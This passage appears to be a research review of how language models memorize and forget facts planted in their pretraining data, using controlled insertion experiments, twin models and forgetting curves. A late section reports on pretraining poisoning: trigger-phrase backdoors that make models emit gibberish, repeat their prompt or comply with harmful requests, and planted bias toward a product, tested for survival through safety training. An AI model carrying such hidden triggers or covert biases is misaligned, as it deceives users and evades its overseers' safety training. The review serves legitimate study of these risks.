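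Using a fact is harder than stating it. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, fine-tuned models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on facts such as that Zorvathine, a metal, melts when cooled below −10 °C. One question asks whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading requires the right conclusion (here, that it would melt), while lenient grading also accepts an answer that only states the fact. Lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones after training on one repeated statement, but only 3 to 4 points higher after training on 24 varied examples.

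Some of the varied examples spelled out consequences of the fact, so they might have taught the models the kind of answer the test required. O'Neill and colleagues checked this by training on 24 varied prompts that asked only for the fact. The gap still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so most of the improvement did not depend on examples that spelled out consequences.

### Paraphrased biographies and test questions in Hubble

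Wei and colleagues combined varied wording with pretraining from scratch on web text. For their Hubble project, they trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens that included invented biographies and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. In the training data for two of the models, every copy of a biography or question was worded differently. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and a program checked that each biography kept all its details.

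One biography describes Dora Sloan, a competitive diver from Phoenix. The easiest test gives the model the biography with one detail missing and a list of candidates to choose from. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies chose correctly every time, and the one trained on paraphrases did so 89% of the time. When the prompt contained only the person's name, the paraphrase model did better at high doses. Varied wording therefore made recall less dependent on the original context, but less accurate when that context was available. This did not hold for the smaller model, which could not generate the details after training on paraphrases.

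The paraphrased test questions had no such benefit, and both models scored at chance on the original MMLU questions. But they may have learned something they couldn't show on a multiple-choice test. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of ordinary text scored only 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Question format also affected results when Wei and colleagues planted questions from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, in multiple-choice form. The more often the model had trained on a question, the worse it did when the same question appeared as a sentence with a blank.

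### Concise facts and a misleading gain

*FictionalQA* reports that models learn facts better from other kinds of text than from a plain list. For the study, GPT-4o invented 100 events and wrote a structured fact sheet about each. It then used the sheets to write news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts, and wrote questions about these documents. One question was where the first pilot test of the "Ring of Silence Protocol" took place (at Lake Ypsilon). The researchers tested their models only on questions that GPT-4o had failed to answer without the document.

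They trained models on a mix of 5% fiction and 95% web text. They tested verbatim learning by having the model reproduce the last 50 tokens of a document, and factual learning with multiple-choice questions. Models trained on the fact sheets soon predicted them almost perfectly, but their predictions of other fact sheets began to get worse almost immediately, and their answers improved least. Models trained on the varied documents answered more questions correctly. This comparison does not isolate the effect of conciseness, because there were far fewer fact sheets than documents, so each sheet had to be repeated much more often to fill the same 5%.

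The researchers also withheld all the material on one third of the events. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 31.9% to 45.3% on questions about the events in training, and from 30.5% to 43.4% on questions about the withheld events. These gains of 13.4 and 12.9 points differ by half a point, which could easily be chance with about 2,000 questions in one group and 1,000 in the other.

Nearly all of the gain was therefore spillover, an effect on questions about texts that had not been planted. The model may have learned what answers in this fictional world tend to look like. It also learned to reject bad options, such as "Western and Eastern", which was among the choices for almost a third of the questions and was often the model's first pick before training. Without the withheld events for comparison, the whole 13.4-point gain would have looked like knowledge of the planted facts. Chang and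 colleagues trained on all 120 of their passages, so they could not make the same check.

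## Random assignment and the comparison model

Researchers can compare against withheld texts, such as the invented events that *FictionalQA* kept out of training, or against a control model. Three recent projects did both. They chose the withheld texts at random but obtained their control models in different ways.

### Hubble: random doses in eight models

Wei and colleagues trained Hubble's eight core models, one for each combination of two sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two amounts of data (100 and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of that data. The "standard" models trained on filtered web text. The "perturbed" models trained on nearly the same text in the same order, but with planted items inserted. Each standard model is the control for the perturbed model of the same size and training length.

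The planted items include passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, court records, chat logs and benchmark questions. Wei and colleagues randomly gave each text a dose of 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256, with fewer levels for the smaller datasets. They deliberately made the groups unequal. For every text with a dose of 256, there are roughly 2 with a dose of 64, 5 with 16, 10 with 4, 10 with 1 and 28 with 0. About half of the texts are left out of training, and the few at the highest dose account for about half of all copies. Low doses need large groups because their effects are small and hard to distinguish from the variation between texts. At a dose of 256, the model has usually memorized the text, so the results vary little and a small group is enough.

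Training programs pack documents end to end into sequences of a fixed length, here 2,048 tokens, with a special token between documents. To plant a text, Wei and colleagues picked a sequence at random, chose a gap between two of its documents, and inserted the text there with the special token on either side. They then trimmed the sequence back to 2,048 tokens without cutting into the planted text. The result looks like ordinary training data, except that planted texts, unlike ordinary documents, never run over into the next sequence. No sequence contains more than one planted text.

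The copies total 79.9 million tokens, which is 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one. Because they are short, averaging about 98 tokens each, they appear in a larger share of sequences. In the smaller set, that share is 1.67%, or about 17 sequences in each batch of 1,024. Wei and colleagues kept the total low because earlier work had found that a model can get noticeably worse when repeated text makes up more than 3% of its data. They found no sign on general benchmarks that the planted items had harmed their models.

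A text assigned a dose of 0 is absent from training only if the web data doesn't contain it either. Wei and colleagues searched the data for long matching stretches and removed 7,540 documents. Doing the same for benchmark questions, which are short, would have removed too many documents, so they instead dropped any question that already appeared in the data.

A researcher can compare texts with different doses in one perturbed model, relying on random assignment to make the groups alike. Or the researcher can compare the same text in the perturbed and standard models, relying on the two training runs being otherwise alike. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the second comparison to test methods for correcting benchmark scores when a model has trained on some of the questions. A good correction of the perturbed model's score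 should match the standard model's score.

In one part of Hubble, Wei and colleagues took pairs of sentences with the same meaning, such as two versions of a news headline, and planted a randomly chosen one from each pair. The other sentence served as an especially close control. If planting had no effect, a model would assign a higher probability to the planted version about half the time, even if some sentences were more predictable than others.

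### The OLMo 2 twin: a coin flip in every pair

Banaei and colleagues randomized within pairs of whole documents. They didn't need to train a control model, because the Allen Institute for AI had already trained one, OLMo 2, and published its checkpoints from before and after mid-training. The institute had also published the data and the seed, the number that determines the training program's random choices, including the order of the data. Banaei and colleagues reconstructed that order and trained a second model from the earlier checkpoint, on the same chunks in the same positions, except where they had substituted their own documents.

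Most of the documents were arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages or posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange. Within each source, the researchers grouped documents by length, then ranked those in each group by how well OLMo 2 predicted them before mid-training. They paired neighbours in each ranking, which gave 7,814 pairs of documents similar in length and difficulty. They flipped a coin to choose which document in each pair to plant and kept the other as its held-out partner.

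Each planted document replaced official chunks, so both models trained on the same number of tokens. The researchers planted some documents up to 32 times, so the 7,814 documents came to 12,414 copies and 67.3 million tokens, or 0.135% of the data. Each copy started at the beginning of a chunk, both in training and when the researchers later scored it. This probably makes the effect a little easier to detect than with documents packed in the usual way.

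A few insertions failed because the training program ignores chunks in which a short sequence of tokens repeats many times in a row. As a result, two of the documents planted once contributed nothing to training. Banaei and colleagues kept them in the analysis, just as clinical researchers count patients who never took their assigned drug as part of the treatment group. Keeping the documents may dilute the estimate slightly, but dropping any after random assignment could make the two groups differ.

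### Two subtractions

Let L(d) be the average log-likelihood per token that a model gives document d. Banaei and colleagues first compute each document's gain:

gain(d) = L(d) in the treated model − L(d) in the control model

They then subtract the partner's gain from the planted document's gain and average over all N pairs:

training effect = (1/N) × sum over pairs of [gain(planted document) − gain(held-out partner)]

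In an invented example, the planted document scores −2.400 nats per token under the control model and −2.350 under the treated model, a gain of 0.050. Its partner goes from −2.410 to −2.380, a gain of 0.030, so the difference for this pair is 0.020 nats per token. Subtracting the control model's score removes whatever makes the document easy or hard to predict. Subtracting the partner's gain removes changes that affect both documents, whether from the other planted items or from differences between the two runs.

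The main analysis covers the 4,832 pairs in which the planted document appeared once and the researchers had checked both documents against all of OLMo 2's training data for shared passages of 40 words or more. The average training effect was +0.0221 nats per token, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0212 to 0.0229. The planted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs.

The coin flips also provide the basis for a significance test. If planting had no effect, the coin flip would change only the sign of each pair's difference, not its size. Banaei and colleagues therefore flipped the signs at random 100,000 times and recalculated the average each time. None of these averages reached the observed average of 0.0221, which lies about 40 standard deviations from zero. The test is valid even though the differences don't follow a bell curve. Their standard deviation is 0.0309, and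 on a bell curve with that spread and the same average, only 76% of pairs would favour the planted document. A minority of extreme pairs therefore probably accounts for much of the spread.

In one part of the experiment, the coin flip worked properly, but the researchers undid it by treating the two groups differently afterwards. For 278 pairs of papers, they planted text derived from the LaTeX source, the code in which scientists write papers, but scored the partner as text extracted from a PDF. The control model had trained on neither document, so its scores should not have differed systematically between the two groups. Yet a randomly chosen planted document scored higher than a randomly chosen partner 84% of the time. When the researchers scored both documents in the same format, the figure fell to 47 or 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance. They left these pairs out of the pooled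 results.

### Papers that gained without being planted

The held-out arXiv partners, papers that neither model had trained on, were on average 0.0421 nats per token more predictable for the treated model than for the control. This spillover is larger than the effect of planting an arXiv paper once, which was 0.0232.

A researcher who looked only at planted papers would measure the sum of the two, 0.0653, and overstate the training effect almost threefold. The table shows the same calculation for the other main sources. All changes are in nats per token, and the Wikipedia row excludes a separate set of edited pages.

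| Source | Planted tokens | Spillover | Training effect of one exposure | Raw gain of a planted document | Raw gain ÷ effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 60.8 million | +0.0421 | +0.0232 | +0.0653 | 2.8 |
| Wikipedia | 1.6 million | +0.0107 | +0.0180 | +0.0287 | 1.6 |
| StackExchange | 0.8 million | +0.0066 | +0.0251 | +0.0317 | 1.3 |

Ranking the sources by raw gain would also put them in the wrong order. The raw gain for a planted arXiv paper is twice that for a planted StackExchange post, but the effect of planting the post is slightly larger.

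The spillover probably occurred because 90% of the planted tokens came from arXiv, and training on thousands of papers makes a model better at predicting papers. But the amount of text doesn't explain everything, since the edited Wikipedia pages received more planted tokens than the other Wikipedia pages, yet unplanted edited pages gained less than the other unplanted Wikipedia pages. Banaei and colleagues therefore don't claim that spillover grows steadily with the number of planted tokens.

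### How much do identical runs differ?

Some of the spillover might instead come from ordinary differences between training runs. Two runs rarely match exactly, even with the same settings. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), a paper on training methods, repeated eight runs with the same data, settings and seed, and the loss changed by up to 0.0029. This usually happens because parallel processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which causes tiny rounding differences that grow during training.

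Changing the seed has a larger effect. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the variation in loss within groups of five small models, each with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the starting parameters varied, 0.0072 when only the order of the data varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources of noise were independent, their combined standard deviation would have been about 0.0105. Either change alone seems to produce most of the variation, although five models give only a rough estimate.

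An occasional odd run can also add noise. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 pretraining runs, ten for each of five model sizes up to 410 million parameters. Training was highly consistent overall, but a few runs were outliers. Researchers with only one treated and one control model can't rule out that either is an outlier.

Most experimenters can't afford repeated runs. *Signal and Noise* (2025) distinguishes between noise caused by the seed, noise caused by data order, and fluctuations between successive checkpoints of a single run. It proposes using the fluctuations over the last few checkpoints to estimate noise without repeating the run.

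The twin experiment had better evidence, because the Allen Institute had also released a mid-training run with the same data in a different order. On documents that Banaei and colleagues had not planted, the two official runs differed by only 0.0001 nats per token on average, so a change of seed can't explain a spillover of 0.0421. Hardware and software are harder to rule out. The institute trained the control on 256 processors, while Banaei and colleagues used 16 and a different implementation of part of the model, and they accept that this may account for some of the shift. But the planted data is the more likely cause, because the institute's other run used 64 processors and still closely matched the control, and because the shift was concentrated in arXiv papers.

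Such differences affect the matched-pair estimate much less. If one run is slightly better at predicting text in general, both documents in a pair benefit, and the subtraction removes the advantage. Noise in individual documents remains, with a standard deviation of 0.0075 between the two official runs. Each difference involves two documents, so this noise adds 2 × 0.0075² to the variance between pairs, about 12% of the total. When the researchers used the official run with the other data order as the control, the average effect was again +0.0221. An exact twin is therefore convenient but not essential for measuring an average, as long as the substitute has trained on the same data with the same settings.

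### Ten experiments in one training run

In the run that tested canaries and watermarks, Bordt and Pawelczyk also planted benchmark questions with answers, synthetic math problems, news articles, and poisoned conversations that train a model to repeat its prompt when a trigger phrase appears. Another research group designed one of the ten experiments without knowing the details of the others. Together the experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens, 1.8% of the training data, which is a far larger share than in Hubble or the twin experiment. The run took 15 days on one machine with eight processors.

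The control was again an official OLMo 2 model. The treated model started from the same random parameters and trained on the same batches, except for the changes the experiments required. The official run was about 19 times as long, so its learning rate was still high at step 100,000, where the treated model's run ended. Bordt and Pawelczyk therefore followed the official schedule for 90,000 steps and then lowered the learning rate to zero over the last 10,000. For the control, they took the official checkpoint from step 90,000 and finished its training in the same way, without the experiments.

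One experiment in the run adjusted doses during training instead of assigning them at random. It used four fictional texts, including the passage about the Martian government. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model gave to the correct answers to questions about the texts. It inserted more paraphrases if the probability was below a target and fewer if it was above. By the end, the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. This shows that adjusting the dose during training can help a model acquire a fact, but it doesn't show the effect of any particular dose, because the program chose doses based on the model's results.

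### Do the experiments affect one another?

All three projects plant many items at once because a separate run for each would be too expensive. The savings come with an assumption that statisticians call no interference: the result for one item must not depend on which other items are present. Bordt and Pawelczyk state the condition for whole experiments. Let Yᵢ be the outcome of experiment i, such as the model's accuracy on math problems. The experiments are independent if, for every i and every set T of other experiments,

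Yᵢ(experiment i alone) has the same distribution as Yᵢ(experiment i together with T)

Nobody can check this directly, because ten experiments can be combined in 1,024 ways and each combination would need its own training run, or several to allow for noise.

Bordt and Pawelczyk therefore use a short approximation, which they call continual pretraining dependence testing. They take a checkpoint from the official run and train it for 100 more steps, with data from experiment j making up about 1% of the tokens. They then measure the outcome of every experiment and compare it with the outcome when they plant nothing:

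entry in row j, column i = Yᵢ(experiment j alone) − Yᵢ(no experiments)

Repeating this for each experiment produces a table. The diagonal shows each experiment's effect on its own outcome, and the other entries show its effects on the other experiments' outcomes. A final row gives the results of training on the data from all the experiments at once.

The test was run on ten benchmarks that were expected to overlap, to check that it can detect dependence. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. Among the experiments themselves, the off-diagonal entries, which measure how training on one experiment's data affects another's result, were small and not statistically significant. Tests with a later checkpoint and with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters gave similar results.

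In some of these tests, they trained a checkpoint for 2,000 steps without planting anything and measured each outcome 20 times to see how much it fluctuated in ordinary training. They then treated any later change smaller than the gap between the highest and lowest readings as insignificant. They describe this range as a valid 95% confidence interval if the readings are independent. Successive checkpoints of one run are unlikely to be independent, so the 95% figure is doubtful, but the range is still a sensible threshold.

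The test has larger gaps than this. An off-diagonal entry shows whether experiment j alone changes outcome i, but the independence condition also requires that j not change the effect of experiment i. Only the final row provides evidence about this, and only for all the experiments together. A hundred steps may also be too few to reveal a dependence that builds up over a full run. The test was unsuitable for one experiment, which measured whether a model could complete texts that the researchers had kept out of the whole training run, because the official checkpoint had already trained extensively on the relevant data.

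Some evidence comes from full runs. Bordt and Pawelczyk reproduced the main findings of five earlier papers whose experiments had used separate runs. For Hubble, Wei and colleagues trained three more models with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Of the inserted material, the first model's data included only the copyright texts, the second's only the privacy texts, and the third's only the benchmark questions. Each model behaved like the original perturbed model on the texts they had in common. This comparison is a more direct check than a short continuation, but it can't show whether one biography affects how well the model memorizes another.

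That gap matters because the twin experiment found large effects between texts of the same kind. The results are compatible because planting thousands of arXiv papers can make other arXiv papers more predictable without affecting a model's memory of a canary or its accuracy on math problems. Interference is a greater concern when the planted items resemble each other and the measure is as sensitive as log-likelihood.

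The assumption can't hold exactly for individual texts. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) points out that when one model trains on all the texts together, each can influence the result for every other. The paper instead assumes that the training procedure is stable, meaning that no single text changes the model's behaviour very much. This is plausible for one document among millions, but a large set of similar documents can have a substantial combined effect.

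### Randomizing texts and randomizing models

Banaei and colleagues stress that their estimate is for the joint intervention, meaning the average effect of planting a document alongside thousands of others in the same run. The effect of adding one document to otherwise unchanged data could differ, since the model might learn less from a paper after training on many similar ones. The planted paper may also have helped the model predict the paper's held-out partner, in which case the subtraction removes a little of the real effect. With thousands of planted papers, one paper's influence on its partner is probably tiny, but the design can't measure it.

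Using two treated models allows a closer comparison. *LeakScale* (2026) uses adapters, small sets of added parameters that researchers train while leaving the original model unchanged. In each subject area, one adapter trains on half of 1,024 groups of related tasks, a second trains on the other half, and both train on the same background examples. Each group is therefore planted for one adapter and withheld from the other, so researchers can compare results on the same group with and without training on it, instead of relying on a similar group.

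Even this design has only two adapters for each model and subject area, one treated and one control. The twin experiment has 4,832 coin flips to show that planting a document makes that document more predictable. But questions about the model as a whole, such as whether the planted documents made it better at science or more willing to give medical advice, depend on comparing one treated model with one control. More coin flips within the treated model would not add another model to that comparison.

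In Bordt and Pawelczyk's study, for example, the treated model scored 55.15% and the control 55.51% on 10,000 benchmark questions that had been kept out of training. The experiments may have made the model very slightly worse, or the difference may be noise, and a single pair of runs isn't enough to tell which. To find out, researchers would need to train several models, randomly choose which ones receive the planted items, and compare the two groups. That is affordable for small models and short fine-tuning runs, but seldom for pretraining at the scale of Hubble.

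## How quickly planted material is forgotten, and what survives post-training

To follow the effect of planted items throughout training, and not only at the end, Banaei and colleagues scored their documents at 24 matching checkpoints of the treated and control models, saved about 1,000 updates apart. At the last checkpoint before an exposure, the average training effect was within 0.0011 nats per token of zero. It had jumped by the next checkpoint, then shrank, quickly at first and more slowly later. Both models trained on the same ordinary data throughout, so the effect shrank because the treated model forgot the planted material, not because the control model improved on it.

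Checkpoints 1,000 updates apart miss the first part of this curve. Bordt and Pawelczyk recorded the loss on three whole batches of training data at every step. The loss on each batch fell as soon as the model had trained on it, reached its lowest point about 25 steps later, and then slowly rose. The delay is probably another result of momentum.

Memorization of heavily repeated items also fades. In four extra Hubble runs, Wei and colleagues inserted the planted items during only part of training. Memorization of Wikipedia passages planted 256 times rose until the model had trained on the last copy, then declined.

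### The decay constant

Chang and colleagues followed their invented passages for about 1,500 steps after the last of ten exposures. Retention, the share of the gain that remains, fell roughly along a straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of the number of steps. The slope of the line is the decay constant, a:

retention after t₁ steps − retention after t₂ steps ≈ a × log(t₂/t₁)

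A larger constant means faster forgetting. The table gives the constants for the 7-billion-parameter model, starting from the checkpoint at 500 billion tokens. The last two columns come from runs with batches of 128 sequences instead of 2,048.

| Probe | Identical wording | Reworded each time | Identical, small batches | Reworded, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
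| Paraphrase | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Composition | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The paper does not state the base of the logarithm, which is needed to interpret these numbers, but it can be inferred from the paper's estimate of when retention would reach zero. For memorization with identical wording, that estimate is log(tokens) = 11.02. With natural logarithms, this would be about 61,000 tokens, a tiny part of a single batch of 4.2 million. In base 10, it is 105 billion tokens, or about 25,000 steps, which is plausible. The slope must also be in base 10, because a line that falls by 0.25 for every tenfold increase in tokens and reaches zero at 25,000 steps starts at 1.1 after one step, close to the peak retention value of 1. With a natural logarithm, it would start at 2.5.

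The model therefore loses about 25 percentage points of its original gain each time the number of steps grows tenfold. On this line, retention is 60% after 100 steps and 35% after 1,000. Extrapolating to 10,000 steps gives 10%, but that is far beyond the 1,500 steps that Chang and colleagues observed.

They call the relationship a power law, which is not quite right. Their line is straight when only the time axis is logarithmic, so it eventually reaches zero, whereas a power law is straight when both axes are logarithmic and never reaches zero. This affects one of their main conclusions, that a model cannot learn a fact if the interval between exposures is longer than the time retention takes to reach zero, which they call the learnability threshold. If forgetting followed a power law, some of each gain would always remain and there would be no such threshold. We can't tell from the data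 which is right, because the measurements end long before the line reaches zero.

Composition probes gained least from each exposure but lost their gains most slowly. Rewording the passages generally slowed forgetting, but at the checkpoint after 1.5 trillion tokens, gains on composition probes faded faster with reworded passages (0.19) than with identical wording (0.16). With identical wording, the model also forgot more slowly at this checkpoint than at earlier ones. This seems to be due to the lower learning rate, because the difference disappeared when the researchers used the same constant rate at every checkpoint.

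Smaller batches led to faster forgetting. For memorization with identical wording, the estimated time to zero fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion, a 37-fold drop. Most of that drop comes from measuring time in tokens, since each small batch contains a sixteenth as many. Measured in training steps, the estimate fell from about 25,000 to about 11,000. The researchers also reset the optimizer in these runs, which could have affected the result, but other small-batch runs that kept the optimizer state gave similar constants, between 0.27 and 0.31.

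*Octen-WebGR* (2026) reports a different pattern for a search model that generates web page identifiers. A larger batch produced a larger gain from each exposure, and the gain then faded at the same rate as with smaller batches. The model and its task are unusual, so this doesn't refute Chang and colleagues, but it suggests that their batch-size result may not hold everywhere.

### Do real documents fade along the same line?

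In the twin experiment, the average training effect was 68% of its measured peak 1,000 to 2,000 updates after the exposure, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 updates, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. Using the middle of each range, we can fit curves through the first and last points and compare their values at 5,000 updates with the observed 39%. A logarithmic line, which falls by about 50 percentage points for every tenfold increase in updates, gives 42%. A power law gives 34%, and exponential decay, in which the effect loses a fixed proportion at every update, gives 48%. The logarithmic line fits best, but this comparison rests on a single point.

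The slope is twice as steep as the one Chang and colleagues found, but they measured retention from the actual peak. In the twin experiment, the first checkpoint after an exposure came 495 updates late on average. The effect had already shrunk by then, so the measured peak is too low and all three percentages are upper bounds.

Chang and colleagues' line suggests how much the delay matters. For memorization with identical wording, only 43% of the gain is left after 495 steps. If we treat that 43% as the peak and extend the line, we get 72%, 41% and 15% of that peak at the three times, while Banaei and colleagues measured 68%, 39% and 19%. The close match is partly luck, because the two experiments used different models, batch sizes, learning rates and numbers of exposures, and the line for reworded passages gives 77%, 51% and 29%. Still, the true retention in the twin experiment could easily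 be less than half of the reported figures.

The percentages also combine documents that the model forgot at different learning rates. The rate fell steadily to zero during mid-training, so its average over the 1,000 updates after update 2,000 was more than six times its average over the 1,000 after update 20,000. The three percentages also don't follow one group of documents over time, because the 19% figure can come only from documents planted in the first half of the run. Later ones had fewer than 12,000 updates left.

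*Octen-WebGR* measures time as the sum of the learning rates since the last exposure, to account for changes in the learning rate. Its model had half forgotten a training example by a sum of about 0.42 and had forgotten it completely above about 0.56. Counting steps was misleading because some examples were followed by 5,900 more steps at such low learning rates that the model retained them as well as later examples. These thresholds probably don't apply to other models, but the unit would make experiments with different learning rate schedules easier to compare.

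### Weight decay and interference

One possible cause of forgetting is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks most parameters slightly at every update. If λ is the weight decay and η₁, η₂ and so on are the learning rates of the later updates, the share of an earlier update that is still in the parameters after T steps is

(1 − η₁λ) × (1 − η₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

In the twin experiment, λ was 0.1 and the learning rates over the whole stage added up to about 0.89, so weight decay by itself removed at most 9% of an early update. The effect on the documents fell by about 80%, so most of the forgetting must have another cause.

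Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, tested how weight decay affects forgetting. They planted benchmark questions in the training data of a model with 124 million parameters, then continued training with four values of λ. Higher values made the model forget faster, but in every case it forgot faster than the product above implies. In a further test, it also forgot without weight decay.

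They used the product to estimate forgetting in models too large for such experiments, and concluded that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data. This estimate assumes a weight decay of 0.1. The early data may still have an indirect influence, because it determined the parameters from which later training started.

The other cause is interference, where an update that improves the model's predictions of one text can worsen its predictions of another. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, traced changes in the loss on memorized texts in Pythia models back to individual training influences. For texts with many copies in the data, updates from other training data often pushed the parameters in a conflicting direction, which caused forgetting. They suggest that this is why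 such texts need so many copies to be memorized. Memorization and forgetting both involved the lower layers most.

If interference is the main cause of forgetting, a model should forget more when it trains on new text than when it repeats text it has already seen. Bordt and colleagues found this when they trained the small model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead of on new data. Its advantage on the planted questions shrank at first but then levelled off above zero.

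### Has the model lost a text that it no longer recites?

Bordt and colleagues also planted questions from four benchmarks in the training data of OLMo-7B, at a dose of 4. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points. After 25,000 more steps on ordinary data, 87% of that gain had disappeared, and on two of the benchmarks the score no longer differed significantly from the score before planting. In the small model, the gain eventually disappeared even for questions with a dose of 144.

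A model can fail a memorization test and still have traces of the text in its parameters. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* that this is common. They studied texts that were too irregular to compress well and appeared only once in the training data of two open models, Pythia-1B and Amber-7B. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of a text and counted how many edits would turn its continuation into the next 64 tokens of the original. For some texts, the continuation was more than 50 edits away at step 10,000 but fewer than 10 away at a later checkpoint, even though the model had not trained on the text again.

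The researchers then returned to the checkpoint at step 10,000 and added a little random noise to every parameter. They did this 200 times for each text and kept the continuation closest to the original. This recovered many of the apparently forgotten texts, about as accurately as at the later checkpoint. The same procedure did not recover texts that the model had trained on but never memorized, or texts that it had not yet trained on. Drawing 200 continuations from the unaltered model, at several temperatures, did not recover the forgotten texts. However, the unaltered model already assigned them a higher probability than it assigned the other two groups. Duan and colleagues call this latent memorization, and conclude that later training can hide a memory without removing it.

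Their controls rule out the possibility that 200 random attempts would eventually produce any text, but not that the model learned from similar texts. The published examples include a notice from an Ubuntu chat channel and a website disclaimer, both of which look like templates. The researchers excluded texts that shared 30 consecutive tokens with other training data, but slightly altered variants could remain, and Huang and colleagues found that such variants explained much of the apparent memorization of rare texts. Perhaps the model was gradually learning the template between the two checkpoints, and the noise happened to push it in the same direction.

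The unseen texts are a poor control for this explanation because Duan and colleagues selected the latent texts, but not the unseen ones, for the model's ability to reproduce them later. Researchers could solve this problem by randomly choosing one of two similar texts to plant, waiting until the model no longer reproduces it, and testing whether noise recovers it more often than the held-out text.

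Duan and colleagues also found no general decline in recitation between their checkpoints. This is consistent with the forgetting curves, which fall most steeply soon after an exposure and then flatten. They measured recitation by counting edits, which is less sensitive than log-likelihood, so they could have missed a small average decline.

### The average effect survives post-training, but the documents change

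Banaei and colleagues put both of their models through the official OLMo 2 post-training recipe, with the same data in the same order. The control had to go through it too, because post-training changes the probabilities a model assigns to ordinary documents. The table shows the average training effect for documents with one exposure. The fourth column is the average divided by the standard deviation across pairs, and the last is the correlation between each pair's effect at that stage and its effect after mid-training.

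| Stage | Average effect, nats per token | Share remaining | Effect ÷ spread | Correlation with mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | 0.0221 | 100% | 0.71 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0155 | 70% | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Preference training | 0.0199 | 90% | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0196 | 89% | 0.55 | 0.32 |

The average difference in log-likelihood between planted documents and their partners fell after supervised fine-tuning, then rose after preference training, although the planted documents were not added again. Preference training may have widened differences in log-likelihood in general rather than brought back a hidden memory. The spread between pairs grew even more than the average did, so the planted documents became harder to tell apart from their partners.

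The low correlations show that a pair with a large effect after mid-training could have a small one in the finished assistant, and vice versa. Some of this is probably noise, since post-training can slightly shift any document's score, whether or not the model trained on it. Before post-training, a randomly chosen planted StackExchange post had a larger gain than a randomly chosen held-out one 96% of the time, compared with 75% after reinforcement learning. For arXiv papers, the figure rose from 72% to 74%.

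Learning rates may help explain why so much of the average survived. Summed over all updates, the learning rate was about 0.20 for supervised fine-tuning and only about 0.004 for preference training, compared with 0.89 for mid-training. Yet preference training lowered the correlation from 0.59 to 0.34, so a stage with a small sum can still change the effects of individual documents.

The researchers scored the documents as plain text, without the conversation format that users would see. The result shows that a single exposure leaves a trace that is still detectable after post-training, but not that the assistant would recite the document or use its contents.

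### Planted behaviours after alignment training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether an unwanted behaviour planted in pretraining data survives post-training. They trained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, including invented conversations that demonstrated the behaviour. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training to make the models helpful and harmless, and compared them with models pretrained without the conversations.

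The researchers planted four behaviours, each in separate models. Three depended on a trigger phrase in the prompt: answering with gibberish, repeating the prompt, and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, which had no trigger, was to favour one product over another, or to state a false comparison as fact, whenever a user asked about it. The researchers chose the favoured product at random so that a preference the model already had would not consistently be mistaken for an effect of the planted text.

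When the conversations made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, every behaviour except compliance with harmful requests was still measurable after post-training. The gibberish response persisted even at 0.001%. These doses are much larger than a single exposure. At 0.1%, the planted conversations totalled about 100 million tokens, more than all the documents in the twin experiment combined, and they all taught the same behaviour. They were also scattered at random through pretraining, so new examples kept appearing until near the end.

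It is unclear whether the attempt to plant compliance with harmful requests failed because safety training removed the behaviour or because the models never learned it properly. When the prompt contained the trigger, the models often produced incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models, trained on only about 5% of OLMo's usual data, may not have been capable enough. They contrast their result with earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in which behaviours planted during fine-tuning survived safety training.

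Zhang and colleagues also can't say what share of each behaviour survived. The behaviours appear in conversations, which a model handles poorly before post-training, so the researchers had no reliable earlier measurement. They call a behaviour "persistent" if the treated model still differed measurably from the control at the end. The 89% from the twin experiment is a share of an earlier effect, so the two results can't be compared directly.

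Bordt and Pawelczyk reproduced the prompt-repeating behaviour in their shared training run, but tested the model only before post-training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues as further evidence that planted behaviours can survive supervised fine-tuning and preference training. That study and the one by Zhang and colleagues tested only what chatbots write, so the 2026 paper examines whether a planted behaviour can also survive the longer training that prepares a model to act as an agent.

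## How repetition and corpus size change what is retained

A typical fact appears in training data much less often than the behaviours Zhang and colleagues planted. Whether the model learns it depends on how much of the gain from each mention remains by the next one.

When Chang and colleagues planted their invented passages ten times, the model lost only part of each gain in log-probability before the next exposure, so each new gain started from a higher point. On average, the first exposure produced the largest gain and later ones added roughly equal amounts, but this average excludes exposures that produced no gain.

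### How far apart can the exposures be?

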